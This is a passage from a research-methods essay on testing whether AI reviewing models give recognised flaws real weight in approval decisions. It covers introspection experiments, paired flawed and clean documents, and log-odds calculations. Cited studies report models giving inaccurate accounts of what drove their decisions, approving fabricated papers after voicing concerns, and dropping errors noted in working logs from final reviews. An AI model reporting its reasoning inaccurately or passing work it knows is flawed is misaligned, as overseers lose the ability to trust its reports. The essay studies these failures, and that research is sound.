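Asking a model about a flaw can change its decision as well as its description of the flaw. In *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), a small self-published experiment, two Claude models estimated quantities after reading a misleading figure, such as a population for Senegal about three times the real one. The estimates moved towards the misleading figures by an average of 10.4%. When the prompt also asked the model to list anything that could bias its estimate, the average fell to 5.4% if the list came first and 3.5% if the estimate came first. A model that has just answered a question about conflicting clauses may likewise reject a contract it would normally have approved.

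### Questioning a copy of the conversation

The researcher can stop just before the model decides and copy the whole conversation, including the instructions, the document and everything the model has written so far. The researcher then asks one copy about the document and lets the other decide without a question. The answer can't affect the approval because it never enters the copy that decides. If several agents share the work, the researcher copies the conversation of the agent that writes the approval.

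The researcher can easily put different questions to different copies of the model. One copy might be asked an open question, such as "What would you want changed before signing this?", and another a direct question about conflicts between clauses. If the model names the Tokyo clause only in reply to the direct question, the wording of that question probably helped it a lot. The researcher needs to ask each question many times, because a model's replies vary from run to run.

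Huang and colleagues used a closely related design. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds while up to three of them, the attackers, argued for a false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each of the other agents the question in a separate call, using that agent's role and its memory of the last five rounds, and kept the reply out of the discussion. With three attackers, the other agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of the turns after they had been exposed to it, but endorsed it publicly in 19.7%. Without attackers, 0.6% of agents ended up giving the false answer, so the private questions alone were not causing it.

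Huang and colleagues asked their private questions between rounds, not when an agent spoke. An agent could reject the false answer in the discussion, hear two more agents defend it, and then give it privately. That may explain why agents had publicly rejected the false answer in 7.4% of the turns after which they privately gave it. To check that timing hadn't produced their main results, the researchers looked separately at agents who spoke first or last in a round, where they could match the private answer to what the agent had heard before speaking, and the results held. Copying a review immediately before the approval avoids this timing problem.

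It would also improve on Fukui's fixed questions at turns 9 and 16. If a worker's answer at turn 9 stayed in its own conversation, the question could have affected what the worker did afterwards, including whether it raised the flaw.

The copied conversation can't show that the deciding copy, which was never questioned, had recognised the flaw. Attention carries information only forward through the text, so both copies have the same activations for the contract itself. Those activations contain enough information about the two clauses for the questioned copy to describe the conflict. But that copy might compare the clauses only when it processes the question, which the deciding copy never receives. A correct answer therefore shows only that the model could have identified the conflict when it decided.

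Evidence about the unquestioned copy has to come from its activations. *Silent Dissent* (2026) gives an example from debates in which agents gave up their original answer to agree with a majority. The researchers found the premise behind the original answer in the activations of agents from all four models they tested, even after hiding or removing that answer from the conversation. They call this a represented premise rather than a belief, which leaves open whether the agent used it.

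### Whether a correct answer requires introspection

None of these checks requires the model to examine its own processing. An answer about the Tokyo clause describes the contract, so another model with the same text could give it. A model's claim that it noticed the clause while reviewing is about the model itself, and researchers disagree about how much to trust such claims.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense:

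- **Privileged access:** the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone.
- **Second-order computation:** the report comes from a representation of another of the model's representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

They argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection, because everything a model does uses internal states. A model that labels a film review as positive computes the label from its activations, but nobody would call that introspection. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could also be accurate without monitoring anything in the relevant sense.

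Singh and colleagues used these conditions to re-examine two kinds of experiment. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, a classifier sorted sentences into two groups using the model's activations as the model read them. The model then saw some labelled sentences and had to predict the group for new ones. It did well, which could have been because it read its own activations or because it sorted the sentences by meaning, since they described right and wrong acts.

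To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels before training the classifier, so the groups no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common group. They also tested groups based on the main direction in which the activations varied. A simple classifier given only each token's initial list of numbers, before any layer had processed it, matched or beat the model.

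An experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had the same problem. A prompt contradicted something a model had learned, such as the capital of France, and Llama 3 70B had to predict which of three levels matched the strength of its original belief. It was right 46% of the time. A classifier that was given only the initial numbers for "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time. As with a model given only half the contract, if a system with less information does equally well, success doesn't show that the extra information was necessary.

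The other kind of experiment is harder to explain away. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded a model's activations for two prompts that differed in one respect, such as whether the text was in capitals, and subtracted one set from the other. He then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, which he calls concept injection, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

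When the concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time. None of the production models tested reported an injection in 100 trials where no concept was injected. The models often reported an injection before they had written anything that could have revealed the concept, so they must have relied on their activations, which satisfies the privileged access criterion.

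Lindsey requires a model's report of its own state to be accurate and to depend on that state, without the model learning of it by reading its own output. He also requires the model to represent the state internally before reporting it, but he doesn't claim to have shown this directly. He warns that the models may have invented other details in their reports, such as that a thought felt unusually intense.

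Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's trials "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were always true together. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they did not alter its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported an injection in these trials when they could answer only "injection" or "nothing". When the models were also offered "the text was manipulated", Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened.

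These models were probably detecting anything unusual, rather than interference with their activations specifically. The same may be true of Claude, but Singh and colleagues had no access to the activations of the models Lindsey used, so they couldn't test them. They also acknowledge that a model could pass their harder test without second-order computation. In the 2026 version of his paper, Lindsey suggests that a mechanism for detecting unusual activations could explain his results.

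Later work has strengthened the case that models detect something real. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied any injection, although its activations showed a clear signal that faded in the last layers. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false positives. Its choice among nine concepts carried 1.05 bits of information about the injected one, up from 0.61. Perfect identification would carry about 3.2 bits if the concepts were equally common, so the model did much better than guessing but was far from reliable.

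Training can raise detection much further. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which investigates the circuit behind detection, cites a model that reached 95.5% accuracy with no false positives after light additional training. Singh and colleagues point out that such training may create a new mechanism instead of revealing an existing one. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) leaves open whether models without extra training have privileged access.

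The evidence from other tasks is no clearer. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared what models said about sentences with the probabilities they assigned to them. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

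The most useful result for document review is that Qwen denied injections that its activations had registered. A model that reports noticing nothing wrong with a contract may likewise have registered the flaw, so a failed probe answer doesn't prove that the model missed it. A correct description of the Tokyo clause, however, passes the test whichever side is right about introspection.

### Asking what moved the decision

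The introspection debate matters much more when a model explains why it approved. The most carefully controlled positive result that Singh and colleagues found comes from Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to choose flats, refrigerators, holidays and other things for 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five features, such as price or size. The model saw examples of their choices but never the weights.

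When the researchers asked the model how much each feature mattered, its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights that governed its choices. For a model without this training, the correlation was only 0.10, so common sense about what people want could not explain the result. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74. Models can therefore give partly accurate accounts of what drives their decisions. But these accounts described lasting preferences, not the cause of a particular choice, and the researchers could tell that they were partly accurate only by comparing them with weights measured from the model's choices.

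*The Self-Report Inversion* shows that a single answer can reveal little about what influenced a model. When asked what could bias the estimate, the models named the misleading figure almost every time, whether or not it had moved their estimates. This was a reasonable reply, but it didn't show whether the figure had influenced them. When asked what had actually changed the estimate, they named the figure in 8.9% of trials if they gave the list before the estimate and 5.0% if they gave it after.

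The answers about actual influence were somewhat informative. The models named the figure in 10 of the 24 trials (42%) where the estimate had moved at least 15% towards it, and in 15 of the other 336 (4.5%). Most claims of influence therefore came from trials without a shift of that size, and 14 of the 24 shifts went unreported. Some of this may be noise, because an estimate can move 15% by chance.

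An answer can depend on the model's internal states and still be false. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intended, although he had put it there.

Suppose a reviewing model approves the licence agreement and writes that the clash between Singapore and Tokyo nearly stopped it. We can't check that claim against the answer key, and asking the model again would only produce another such claim. If the claim is true, the model should approve the agreement less often with the Tokyo clause than without it.

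## Measuring how much the flaw changes the approval

To check the claim that the Tokyo clause nearly stopped the approval, a researcher can have the model review the licence agreement many times with and without the clause, and count the approvals in each case. One agreement shows little about flaws in general, so the full experiment uses many documents.

### Building the pairs

Each document has two versions, one with a keyed defect and one clean control. The model reviews each version in a new conversation, under the same instructions, and must end by choosing "approve" or "return". Fukui's groups never had to make that choice. Any private question goes to a separate copy of the conversation.

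A model's decisions vary from run to run, so the researcher repeats each review. The researcher also needs many agreements, because those in a small set may share some quirk. Reviewing 200 agreements once each is more informative than reviewing 20 agreements ten times each.

A third version with a harmless edit shows whether the model reacts to the flaw or to any change in the text. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, made such versions of scientific papers by switching between British and American spelling, moving captions or adding small language mistakes. On average, these edits barely changed the scores that automatic reviewers gave, but the content of individual reviews changed a lot. For one system, only about 27% of the distinct points in a pair of reviews appeared in both.

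The documents should also be new to the model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that recent Claude models could name the first author of a conference paper from its title alone when the paper had already been accepted or rejected. One version accepted every such paper it reported recognising. A model that has learned a document's reputation may approve it regardless of the flaw the researcher plants.

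Someone also has to grade the flaws by severity. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers and graded them automatically. A model mapped each paper's claims and evidence as a network, and contradictions fewer steps from a main claim counted as more severe. Reviewing systems caught more of the contradictions close to a main claim, which Teo and colleagues take as support for the scale. But papers usually repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so those contradictions may just be easier to find. For contracts, it would be safer to have lawyers grade each flaw by its likely cost to the client before they see any model's review.

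### Calculating the weight

In an invented example, a model reviews 200 pairs of agreements, each with a clean version and a flawed version, and reviews each version once. It approves 180 of the clean versions and 150 of the flawed ones, so its approval rate falls from 90% to 75%.

The weight, as defined earlier, is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. A difference in probabilities is easy to read, but it is awkward for comparing models, because a model that approves only 10% of clean documents could never show a fall of 15 points. Statisticians often use log-odds instead. The odds of approval are the number of approvals divided by the number of refusals, and the weight in log-odds is the change in their natural logarithm:

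ln(150/50) − ln(180/20) = 1.10 − 2.20 = −1.10

The result is negative because the flaw lowers the odds of approval, from 9:1 to 3:1. Like d', this weight depends on both rates, so a model can't get a large weight just by rejecting most documents.

To test whether the fall in approval could be chance, the researcher applies McNemar's test to the pairs in which the two decisions differ. Suppose the model approved both versions in 142 pairs, neither in 12, only the clean version in 38, and only the flawed version in 8. If the flaw made no difference, each of the 46 pairs with differing decisions would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 100,000 experiments. An approximate 95% interval for the fall in approval runs from 9 to 21 percentage points.

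A regression can take in repeated reviews and severity as well:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = αᵢ + βF + γFS

Here p is the probability of approval and αᵢ is a baseline for document i, since some agreements are easier to approve than others. F is 1 if the flaw is present and 0 if not. S is the severity grade, starting at 0 for a minor flaw. So β is the weight of a minor flaw, and γ is what each further grade adds. If the baseline is 90%, with β = −0.4 and γ = −0.5, the model approves about 86% of documents with a minor flaw, 79% with a flaw one grade up and 69% with a flaw two grades up. If γ is close to zero, a voided liability cap lowers approval about as much as a misnumbered schedule.

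A concern-to-report mechanism should produce a negative γ for many kinds of flaw. The researcher can test this by estimating β and γ separately for conflicts over courts, liability and confidentiality.

The regression and the simple calculation can give different weights for the same data. If severity is left out and each version is reviewed once, a regression with a separate baseline for each document uses only the 46 pairs with different decisions and estimates the weight as ln(8/38) = −1.56. This is the change for a given document, whereas the simple calculation's −1.10 is the change across the whole set, which mixes agreements the model almost always approves with others it approves only some of the time. Researchers can use either method, provided they use the same one throughout.

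### A flaw that should block approval

It is hard to say whether −1.10 is a lot or a little. The researcher can find out by planting another flaw in the same agreements, one that the instructions explicitly call blocking, such as a missing signature page. Suppose the model approves 5% of those versions. The weight is then:

ln(0.05/0.95) − ln(0.90/0.10) = −2.94 − 2.20 = −5.14

The conflict over courts has about a fifth of that weight. Whether it should count for more is a legal question, but the researcher knows that the model can refuse approval in this setting and how strongly it does so when told to.

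Without this benchmark, a weight near zero might only mean that the model approves everything. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two open models review 165 submissions to a machine learning conference. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances 6.8. The models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group. One of the models also decided which papers to accept, and it agreed with the conference at the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6. With averages that high, the rule would accept almost everything, and the model probably did too.

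The comparison with a blocking flaw can also mislead, because an instruction that names a flaw tells the model what to look for. Part of the larger weight may come from the model finding that flaw more often. The researcher can reduce this problem by limiting both sides of the comparison to flaws the model recognised.

In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a model audited 23 research artifacts designed for AI agents to read, each with a planted flaw. It correctly called the flaw critical in 22 of them, but scored the affected quality higher than the scoring rubric allowed. In 17 of the 23, it also rounded the overall average up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold. This is good evidence that a model can recognise a critical flaw and still give it too little weight. The flaws may still have lowered the scores somewhat, but measuring by how much would require scores for the same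 artifacts without the flaws.

### Why the clean rate matters

Suppose the model in the invented example recognised the flaw in 160 of the 200 agreements and approved 118 of those. A report could truthfully say that it approved 74% of the flaws it recognised. That sounds damning, but the same 74% is compatible with very different weights:

| Clean partners approved (of 160) | Flawed versions approved (of 160) | Weight in log-odds |
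|---|---|---|
| 118 (74%) | 118 (74%) | 0 |
| 144 (90%) | 118 (74%) | −1.16 |
| 158 (99%) | 118 (74%) | −3.34 |

In the example, the model approved 144 of the clean partners, so the flaw reduced approvals by 26. A low approval rate can also mislead by making a model look strict. If a model approves 20% of the documents whose flaws it recognises and 20% of clean documents, the flaws have no weight in its decisions.

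Fukui's judge failed because it had only the report's wording to go on. The pairs also avoid this problem, because the clean version shows how the model decides about the same document without the flaw, so nobody has to interpret the tone of a review. But the result applies only to the set as a whole. For any one of the 118 approvals, we can't tell whether the model ignored the flaw or considered it and judged it acceptable.

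In the example's other 40 agreements, the model did not recognise the flaws, but it approved 32 of the flawed versions and 36 of the clean ones, a weight of −0.81. With so few pairs, that difference could easily be chance. If it held up in a larger sample, the model might be detecting flaws it can't describe, or something else about the edited text might be lowering approval. The harmless edits would help to separate these explanations. In either case, the experiment measures the weight of the flaw, which may affect the approval other than through the model's recognition of it.

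Sorting the pairs by recognition can introduce bias. In some runs the model writes a more critical review, and in a copy of that conversation it is then more likely both to recognise the flaw and to refuse approval. The clean partners aren't selected this way, so the flaw appears to affect approval more than it does. It is better to question many separate copies about each document and sort the documents by how often those copies recognise the flaw.

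### Concerns raised alongside accepting scores

Peer review offers the closest applied case of a model that voices a concern and approves anyway. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, had GPT-5 write machine learning papers without running any experiments. GPT-5 invented the data and dressed up the results using one of five strategies, or all of them together:

- exaggerated improvements
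- comparisons chosen to favour the new method
- a show of precise statistics
- polished presentation
- a proof with a hidden gap

Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed and scored the papers. A paper passed if its average score reached 7. Jiang and colleagues chose this threshold so that the panel would accept real submissions about as often as ICLR 2025 had. Between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers passed, depending on the strategy. At a slightly lower threshold, the highest pass rate was 82%.

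Jiang and colleagues then used GPT-5 to check whether each review raised a concern about the paper's integrity. For the papers a model had raised a concern about, they calculated how often the same model still gave a passing score. Under three of the six setups, o4-mini gave a passing score to every paper it had raised a concern about.

Those percentages rest on very few papers. The paper's tables give no counts, but the rates of concern make it possible to recover them. For exaggerated improvements, the rates for the three models and for the panel as a whole all fit a total of 86 papers, of which o3 had concerns about 33, o4-mini about 4 and GPT-4.1 about 2. The other setups fit totals of 85 to 88. On these counts, the three figures of 100% come from 4, 2 and 5 papers. Adding up all six setups gives:

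| Reviewer | Papers with a concern | Passing score despite the concern |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 179 | 61 (34%) |
| o4-mini | 27 | 22 (81%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 22 | 11 (50%) |

Two of the 18 published percentages do not correspond to a whole number of papers, so these totals use the nearest count. The model o3 raised most of the concerns and gave a failing score in about two thirds of those cases.

The tables also omit the most important figure, which is how often each model gave a passing score to papers it had no concerns about. For exaggerated improvements, o3 had concerns about 33 papers and passed 11 of them, or 33%. It had no concerns about the other 53, and the published tables are consistent with it having passed, hypothetically, either 40 or 18 of those. If it passed 40, its pass rate was 75% without concerns and 33% with them, but if it passed 18, the two rates were about the same.

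Even with that figure, the papers that drew concerns might have been worse in other ways. A paired test could give the model two versions of the same fabricated paper, one claiming an implausibly large improvement and the other a modest one. It should also use an answer key, because GPT-5 counted any integrity concern, so a complaint about missing code could count even if the reviewer had not recognised a gap in the proof.

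Jiang and colleagues then tried to make the reviewers more careful. They told each model, as part of the normal review, to label the paper as supported or at risk of fabrication and to quote its evidence. The share of papers with at least one concern rose from 57.3% to 86.0%, but the share that passed also rose, from 28% to 44%.

The result doesn't establish that concern and approval are disconnected, because half of the 100 papers were real conference submissions and the published acceptance rates combine them with the fabricated ones. If all 16 extra acceptances were real papers, the panel had improved. The rise in concerns came from o3 alone, and its warnings were not very selective, since it labelled 82% of the fabricated papers as risky but also 45% of the real ones. The result does show that getting a panel to voice more concerns doesn't always make it accept fewer papers, but how much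 weight the models gave to a justified concern is unknown.

### Planted flaws in papers and code

Dycke and Gurevych came much closer to the paired experiment. They took 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing and used a model to break the logic of each, for example by changing the claim that a method outperforms certain earlier methods to say that it outperforms all existing models. They compared the resulting 391 flawed versions with 540 that had harmless edits. Twelve automatic reviewers, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, reviewed the originals and every edited version.

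None of the twelve reviewers reacted significantly more to broken logic than to harmless edits, whether measured by the overall score, the share of positive statements or the number of comments about soundness.

A null result like this could mean that the test was too weak. To check, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer that mentioned each planted flaw and lowered its score a little, and the test clearly detected its reaction. They also measured how far each reviewer separated edits that planted flaws from harmless ones, dividing the difference between their average effects by the spread for harmless edits. The artificial reviewer scored 1.70, the best real one 0.13 and the others between 0.02 and 0.08. A rough calculation that treats the reviews as independent suggests that chance alone would produce about 0.05, so most of these systems gave the flaws hardly any measurable weight.

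The most likely reason is that the models didn't notice the flaws. Dycke and Gurevych asked no private questions, so their experiment can't distinguish a flaw that a model missed from one that it recognised and ignored. *ProReviewer* (2026) later tested several systems on 115 of the flawed papers, and the best system named the planted error in only 27% of its reviews. Some of that system's failures are more relevant to document review, because it had identified the error in its working log but left it out of the final review. The log is better evidence that the system noticed the error than a probe answer would be, since nobody had asked about the error.

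Newer systems find many more planted flaws. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak had created the seven errors that every system missed by deleting information. He did not measure false positives, so some systems may have scored well partly by raising many criticisms. In the study by Teo and colleagues, a system built on Claude Sonnet 4 detected more than 70% of the contradictions that involved a main claim.

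These studies measure detection but not its effect on the verdict. Alharbi was well placed to measure that effect, because his models reviewed 55 manuscripts both with and without planted errors under otherwise identical conditions. He reports scores for the clean manuscripts and detection rates for the flawed ones, but doesn't compare the scores of the two versions. His models detected only 12.1% of the errors, or 22.2% when instructed to cross-check, so any effect on the scores would have come mostly from errors they never mentioned. The same comparison would be much more informative with a system that detects 70% of the errors.

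*PRISM* (Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues, 2026) used naturally occurring flaws instead. The researchers collected reviews written by humans and by five automatic systems for 600 conference papers. A model extracted the criticisms, discarded those it classified as invalid and sorted the rest into critical and minor. Human reviews contained 31% of the critical flaws on average, compared with 35% for the automatic system DeepReview and 22% for CycleReviewer.

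*PRISM* also reports that automatic reviewers are nearly perfect at prioritising critical flaws, but its score for this reflects only the order in which a review lists its criticisms. Each critical flaw counts 2 and each minor one 1, divided by log₂(position + 1), and the total is then divided by the total for the best possible order. A review that lists two minor flaws and then the only critical one scores 0.84 out of 1, and a review that mentions only minor flaws scores 1. CycleReviewer's 0.97 is therefore weak evidence about its priorities and no evidence about whether a critical flaw changed its recommendation. Nobody planted the flaws, so there are also no versions of the same papers without them to compare.

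The order and tone of a review can also differ from what its score suggests. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) describes articles that human assessors scored low. The models mentioned similar limitations in their reviews, but used a more positive tone and did not give low scores. They may have given the limitations too little weight, or they may have disagreed with the humans about how serious the limitations were.

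In code review, a model can also reject a flawed change for a reason unrelated to the flaw. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) introduces a set of malicious pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) and scores separately whether the reviewer blocked the change, identified the actual vulnerability, and supported the diagnosis with evidence from the code. A paired experiment on contracts should likewise record the reasons for each refusal. If the model approves less often when the Tokyo clause is present but cites only payment terms when it refuses, the clause has had an effect, but the model hasn't reported the problem the client needs to know about.

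### Stated and measured weights

After measuring the weights of several flaws, the researcher can prompt a separate copy of the model to rate how much each flaw should count, or how much it would affect the model's own approval, and then compare these ratings with the measured weights. Plunkett and colleagues made this kind of comparison for consumer choices and found a moderate correlation.

For contracts, a good correlation wouldn't be enough, because correlation ignores scale. A model could rank ten flaws in the right order and still exaggerate the influence of most of them. Suppose it rates the blocking flaw at 100 and the conflict over courts at 80. The measured weights were −5.14 and −1.10, so on the same scale the conflict should get about 21. The order would be right, but the model's rating of the conflict's influence on its decisions would be almost four times too high.

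Matton and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, checked, for individual questions, whether a model's explanation cited the concepts that had influenced its answer. To measure influence, they had another model change one concept in a question at a time, such as a piece of medical evidence, and estimated how much each change affected the answer. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some hid the influence of the bias. A reviewing model's explanation for an approval could likewise cite a flaw that had no effect or leave out something that did.

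Researchers can also test whether a model uses its own confidence without asking it to report that confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) does this with the Delegate Game, which adapts an idea from research on animals. A model faces a series of hard questions and can either answer each one or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The goal is for the team to get as many right as possible. A model that can use its own confidence should keep the questions it is likely to get right and delegate the others.

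Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could check whether it kept the ones it had answered correctly. He controlled for signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, because a model could use those without relying on its own confidence. In many models, keeping a question still correlated significantly but weakly with having answered it correctly, and the highest partial correlation was about 0.3. When he replaced past correctness with the uncertainty in the model's answer probabilities, the strongest correlation was nearly 0.5.

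A model's willingness to delegate is separate from its ability to tell which questions it knows, much as the criterion c is separate from d'. An interim report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, found that Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too often. Grok-3 still showed a significant ability to tell which questions it knew on all four question sets. Likewise, a reviewing model that approves nearly everything may still distinguish flawed contracts from clean ones and refuse mostly flawed ones.

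The game also shows a problem with measuring recognition in one conversation and the decision in another. When models chose to answer a question themselves, their answer differed from the one they gave in the earlier test nearly 30% of the time. A model that describes the Tokyo clause when questioned may likewise not recognise it in every review, and each review where it misses the clause moves the measured weight towards zero.

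## Adding and removing the recognition before the decision

Comparing paired documents shows how much a flaw changes approval, but not whether the change happens because the model recognised the flaw. Comparing recognised flaws with missed ones wouldn't show this either, because an obvious flaw is both easier to recognise and more likely to block approval.

Suppose a model reviews 100 contracts with an obvious flaw and 100 with a subtle one. It recognises 90 of the obvious flaws and 20 of the subtle ones. It approves 20% of the contracts with an obvious flaw and 80% of those with a subtle one, whether or not it recognised the flaw. Recognition makes no difference to approval here, yet the model approves 31% of the contracts whose flaw it recognised (34 of 110) and 73% of the rest (66 of 90).

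To find out how recognizing a flaw affects the decision, the researcher has to add or remove the recognition and keep everything else the same. The simplest way is to change what the deciding model reads.

### Five versions of one review

The researcher questions a copy of the conversation just before the decision. If its answer matches the key, the researcher pastes that answer into an unquestioned copy, as a note among its working papers, and lets that copy decide. Other copies get a different note or none. For the licence agreement, the five versions (experimenters call them arms) could be:

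| Arm | What the deciding copy reads before it decides |
|---|---|
| No note | Only the review so far |
| Own description | "All disputes go to arbitration in Singapore, but the Tokyo District Court has exclusive jurisdiction over termination." |
| Neutral note | "The agreement names Singapore as the seat of arbitration and sets out how each party serves notices." |
| False description | "One clause caps the licensee's yearly fees, but another lets the licensor raise them without limit." (The agreement contains no such conflict.) |
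| Description with consequence | The model's own description, then: "If the client terminates, it may have to litigate in both places and be unable to enforce either ruling." |

If adding the model's own description of the conflict lowers approval, and adding the neutral or false notes doesn't, the original failure was an access failure. The model weighs the conflict when the description is in the prompt, but its recognition hadn't reached the original decision. If adding the description changes nothing, the failure was a weighting failure, because the model had the recognition available and approved anyway. If a false description lowers approval as much as a true one, the model is responding to the note rather than the contract. If only the version that states the consequence lowers approval, the model either hasn't worked out how the conflict affects the client or doesn't consider that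 effect unless prompted.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) attributes most errors about when to use a tool to cases where the model judged the need correctly and then acted otherwise. Counting such mismatches can't show whether the judgement was unavailable when the model chose its action, or was available but given too little weight.

### Reading a set of results

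In an invented example, three models each review the same 200 flawed agreements in every arm. When questioned, all three recognise the flaw in every agreement. The table shows how many agreements each model approves.

| Arm | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Neutral note | 73% | 74% | 71% |
| Own description | 30% | 72% | 33% |
| False description | 68% | 73% | 34% |
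| Description with consequence | 24% | 45% | 29% |

The models look identical without a note. Model A's approvals fall sharply when it is given its own description of the flaw and barely change when it is given a false one, so it mainly failed to access the description when deciding. Model B approves almost as often with the description as without it, so it fails to weigh the flaw. Model C refuses whenever a note alleges a flaw, so its fall to 33% is weak evidence of whether it weighs this one.

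It helps to split the effect of a note into parts. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) did this for small models that repeat a software command just after it has failed. The probability of repeating the failed command, out of four candidates, rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a bare acknowledgement that did not indicate success or failure. The presence of the failed command in the record accounted for 83% of the effect, and the content of the error message for little. The largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for current reviewing models, but the method also applies to them.

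For contracts, the effect of the model's own description on the log-odds of approval is the sum of three differences:

(neutral − none) + (false − neutral) + (own − false)

| Part of the effect | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of a note | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| Allegation of a flaw | −0.24 | −0.05 | −1.56 |
| Truth of the allegation | −1.60 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

The bottom row's label is accurate only if the false description is as plausible and as serious as the true one, and such a description is hard to write. A better test is to add the true description to the clean control agreements as well, where the same words are false. If adding it lowers Model A's approvals from 73% to 30% on the flawed agreements but only from 90% to 86% on the clean ones, Model A must have checked the description against the agreement.

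Even then, a note can do more than restore the decision's access to information about the conflict. That information may already have reached the decision, but too weakly to affect it, and the note may have strengthened it by putting it into words. The experiment shows that Model A weighs a conflict that someone states plainly. Only interventions on the model's activations could show how much of that information reached the decision without the note.

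Model B's result needs checking too. The researcher can ask another copy of the model what the note said, to check whether the model overlooked it, and can test whether the model rejects an agreement with a flaw that it has been told is blocking. The sample also limits the conclusion, because the 95% interval for the difference between the neutral note and the description runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 7 if we treat the arms as independent. Comparing the two decisions on each agreement would usually narrow this interval.

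The drop to 45% when the note spells out the consequence suggests that Model B can weigh the conflict when it is given part of the reasoning. But mentioning unenforceable rulings might lead a model to refuse any contract. The researcher therefore also needs to test a false description with an equally alarming consequence, and a neutral note as long as the one that spells out the consequence.

A model that checks other models' answers can accept a false one both because it lacks the relevant facts and because the question does not require it to weigh them. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested two such checkers on 46 false answers that agents had given after reading misleadingly worded output from a tool. The checkers judged each answer with or without the facts that the output left out, and were asked either whether the answer was supported or whether it was correct. Asking about correctness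 instead of support did not by itself reduce acceptance of the false answers, and adding the facts alone reduced it only partly. When the checkers had the facts and were asked about correctness, they rejected all 46 answers.

### Notes that signal what the experimenter wants

A model that reads an unexplained note about two clauses may infer that someone expects it to object. The fall in approval would then reflect the model's guess about the experiment, not the weight it gives to the conflict between them.

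This is a serious objection, because even a phrase without any content can make models more critical. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) began models' replies with "Wait a minute" and let them continue. The phrase could make models object more often to false statements, and in English some objected about as often as when the prompt asked them to verify the claim. A neutral note should therefore interrupt the review in the same way as the description does, with the same opening words if the description begins with a phrase like "One thing before you decide".

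The problem remains when the added text is in the model's own words. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told Claude models about setbacks caused by lenient feedback, such as a report that someone approved without checking. The models wrote notes to themselves about these conversations, then read the notes in new sessions before evaluating 40 sound arguments. Claude Opus 4.7 alleged flaws in about 1% of the arguments without notes and about 60% with them, although the conversations had nothing to do with the arguments. Notes from conversations with users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions with those notes and 22% without them.

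The note might lower approval only because the model guesses that the experimenter wants a refusal. The best protection against this is the clean controls, which pair the same note with an agreement that lacks the flaw. A model acting only on that guess would have as much reason to refuse the clean agreement as the flawed one. If the note lowers approval only where it is true, the contract must also have affected the decision.

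Other controls deal with how the note reaches the model:

- The researcher can present it as the model's own working note, a colleague's comment or a message from the client. If it lowers approval only when it comes from the client, the model is probably deferring to the client.
- The prompt can describe the task as routine work in some runs and as an experiment in others. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) does this with classic psychology experiments, naming the experiment in some prompts and disguising it in others. It also replaces the textbook material with invented content, in case the model has learned the expected result.
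- Any warning about the note must appear in the arm without a note too. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) tests the instruction "When using external information, evaluate it critically" both with and without external information, because the instruction could change decisions by itself.

### When the reply already states the flaw

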